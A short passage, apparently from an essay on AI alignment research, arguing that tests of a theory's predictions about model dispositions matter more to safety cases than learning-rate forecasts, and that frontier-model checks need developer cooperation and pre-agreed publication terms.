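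For alignment, the test on dispositions should count most. A theory that passed it would be valuable even if it never improved a learning rate. Even perfect predictions of learning rates would, on their own, add little to a safety case.

Researchers can run most of these tests on open models, whose developers publish the data and intermediate checkpoints. Checking a forecast on a frontier model would require the developer's cooperation, including permission to publish the result if the forecast fails. METR's experience with redactions suggests that researchers should settle those terms before the training run starts.
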